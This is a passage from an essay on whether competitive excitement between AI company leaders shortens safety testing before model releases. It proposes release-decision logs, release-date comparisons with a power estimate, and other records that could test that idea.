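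The decision may still have been a mistake. The company had an obvious interest in concluding that its burdensome promise was useless, and people can persuade themselves of convenient things without competitive arousal. OpenAI's pause six months later showed that a leading company could stop training for two weeks without its rivals doing the same and remain competitive.

### Records that would help

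None of these accounts measured arousal. They rely on interviews, public statements and announcement dates, and many of the interviewees had taken sides. Roose may be right about what drives each leader, but a description of someone's character does not show how he felt when he approved a release, or whether that feeling changed his decision.

A leader's later regret might be a sign that a decision was made in the heat of the moment. In late February 2026, after the US government broke with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, saw the feud between the two companies as a problem for AI safety. A few days after the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI should not have rushed it. But the agreement had by then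 drawn heavy criticism, and he may have regretted the criticism rather than the decision itself.

The most useful record would be a log of each release decision. Before a competitor announced anything, the company would write down its planned release date, its planned tests and the most risk it would accept. The log would record every later change, who asked for it and why. If leaders repeatedly cut tests within a day or two of a rival's launch and restored them after a week, temporary excitement would be a plausible cause. Strategy would be a better explanation if the cuts lasted and followed estimates of lost sales.

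Public release dates could help separate rivalry from ordinary competition. If only the business matters, OpenAI should respond in the same way to equally threatening products from Google and Anthropic. If personal rivalry matters too, it should respond more strongly to Anthropic's. If OpenAI announced something within five working days of 22% of Google's releases and 44% of Anthropic's, researchers would need about 70 releases from each competitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about six years at 12 releases a year from each.

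Planned release dates would be better evidence than public ones, as o3-mini shows. Companies could share them with outside researchers after a delay, along with how long each safety test took and how many problems it found. Lawsuits have already made some of OpenAI's early emails public, and messages from the days around a rival's launch might show whether people were discussing customers, safety or simply winning.

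Researchers could measure arousal itself only if leaders wore heart monitors in the meetings where they decide on releases. They could then compare heart rates in meetings held just after a rival's launch with those in meetings about equally important decisions that involved no rival.
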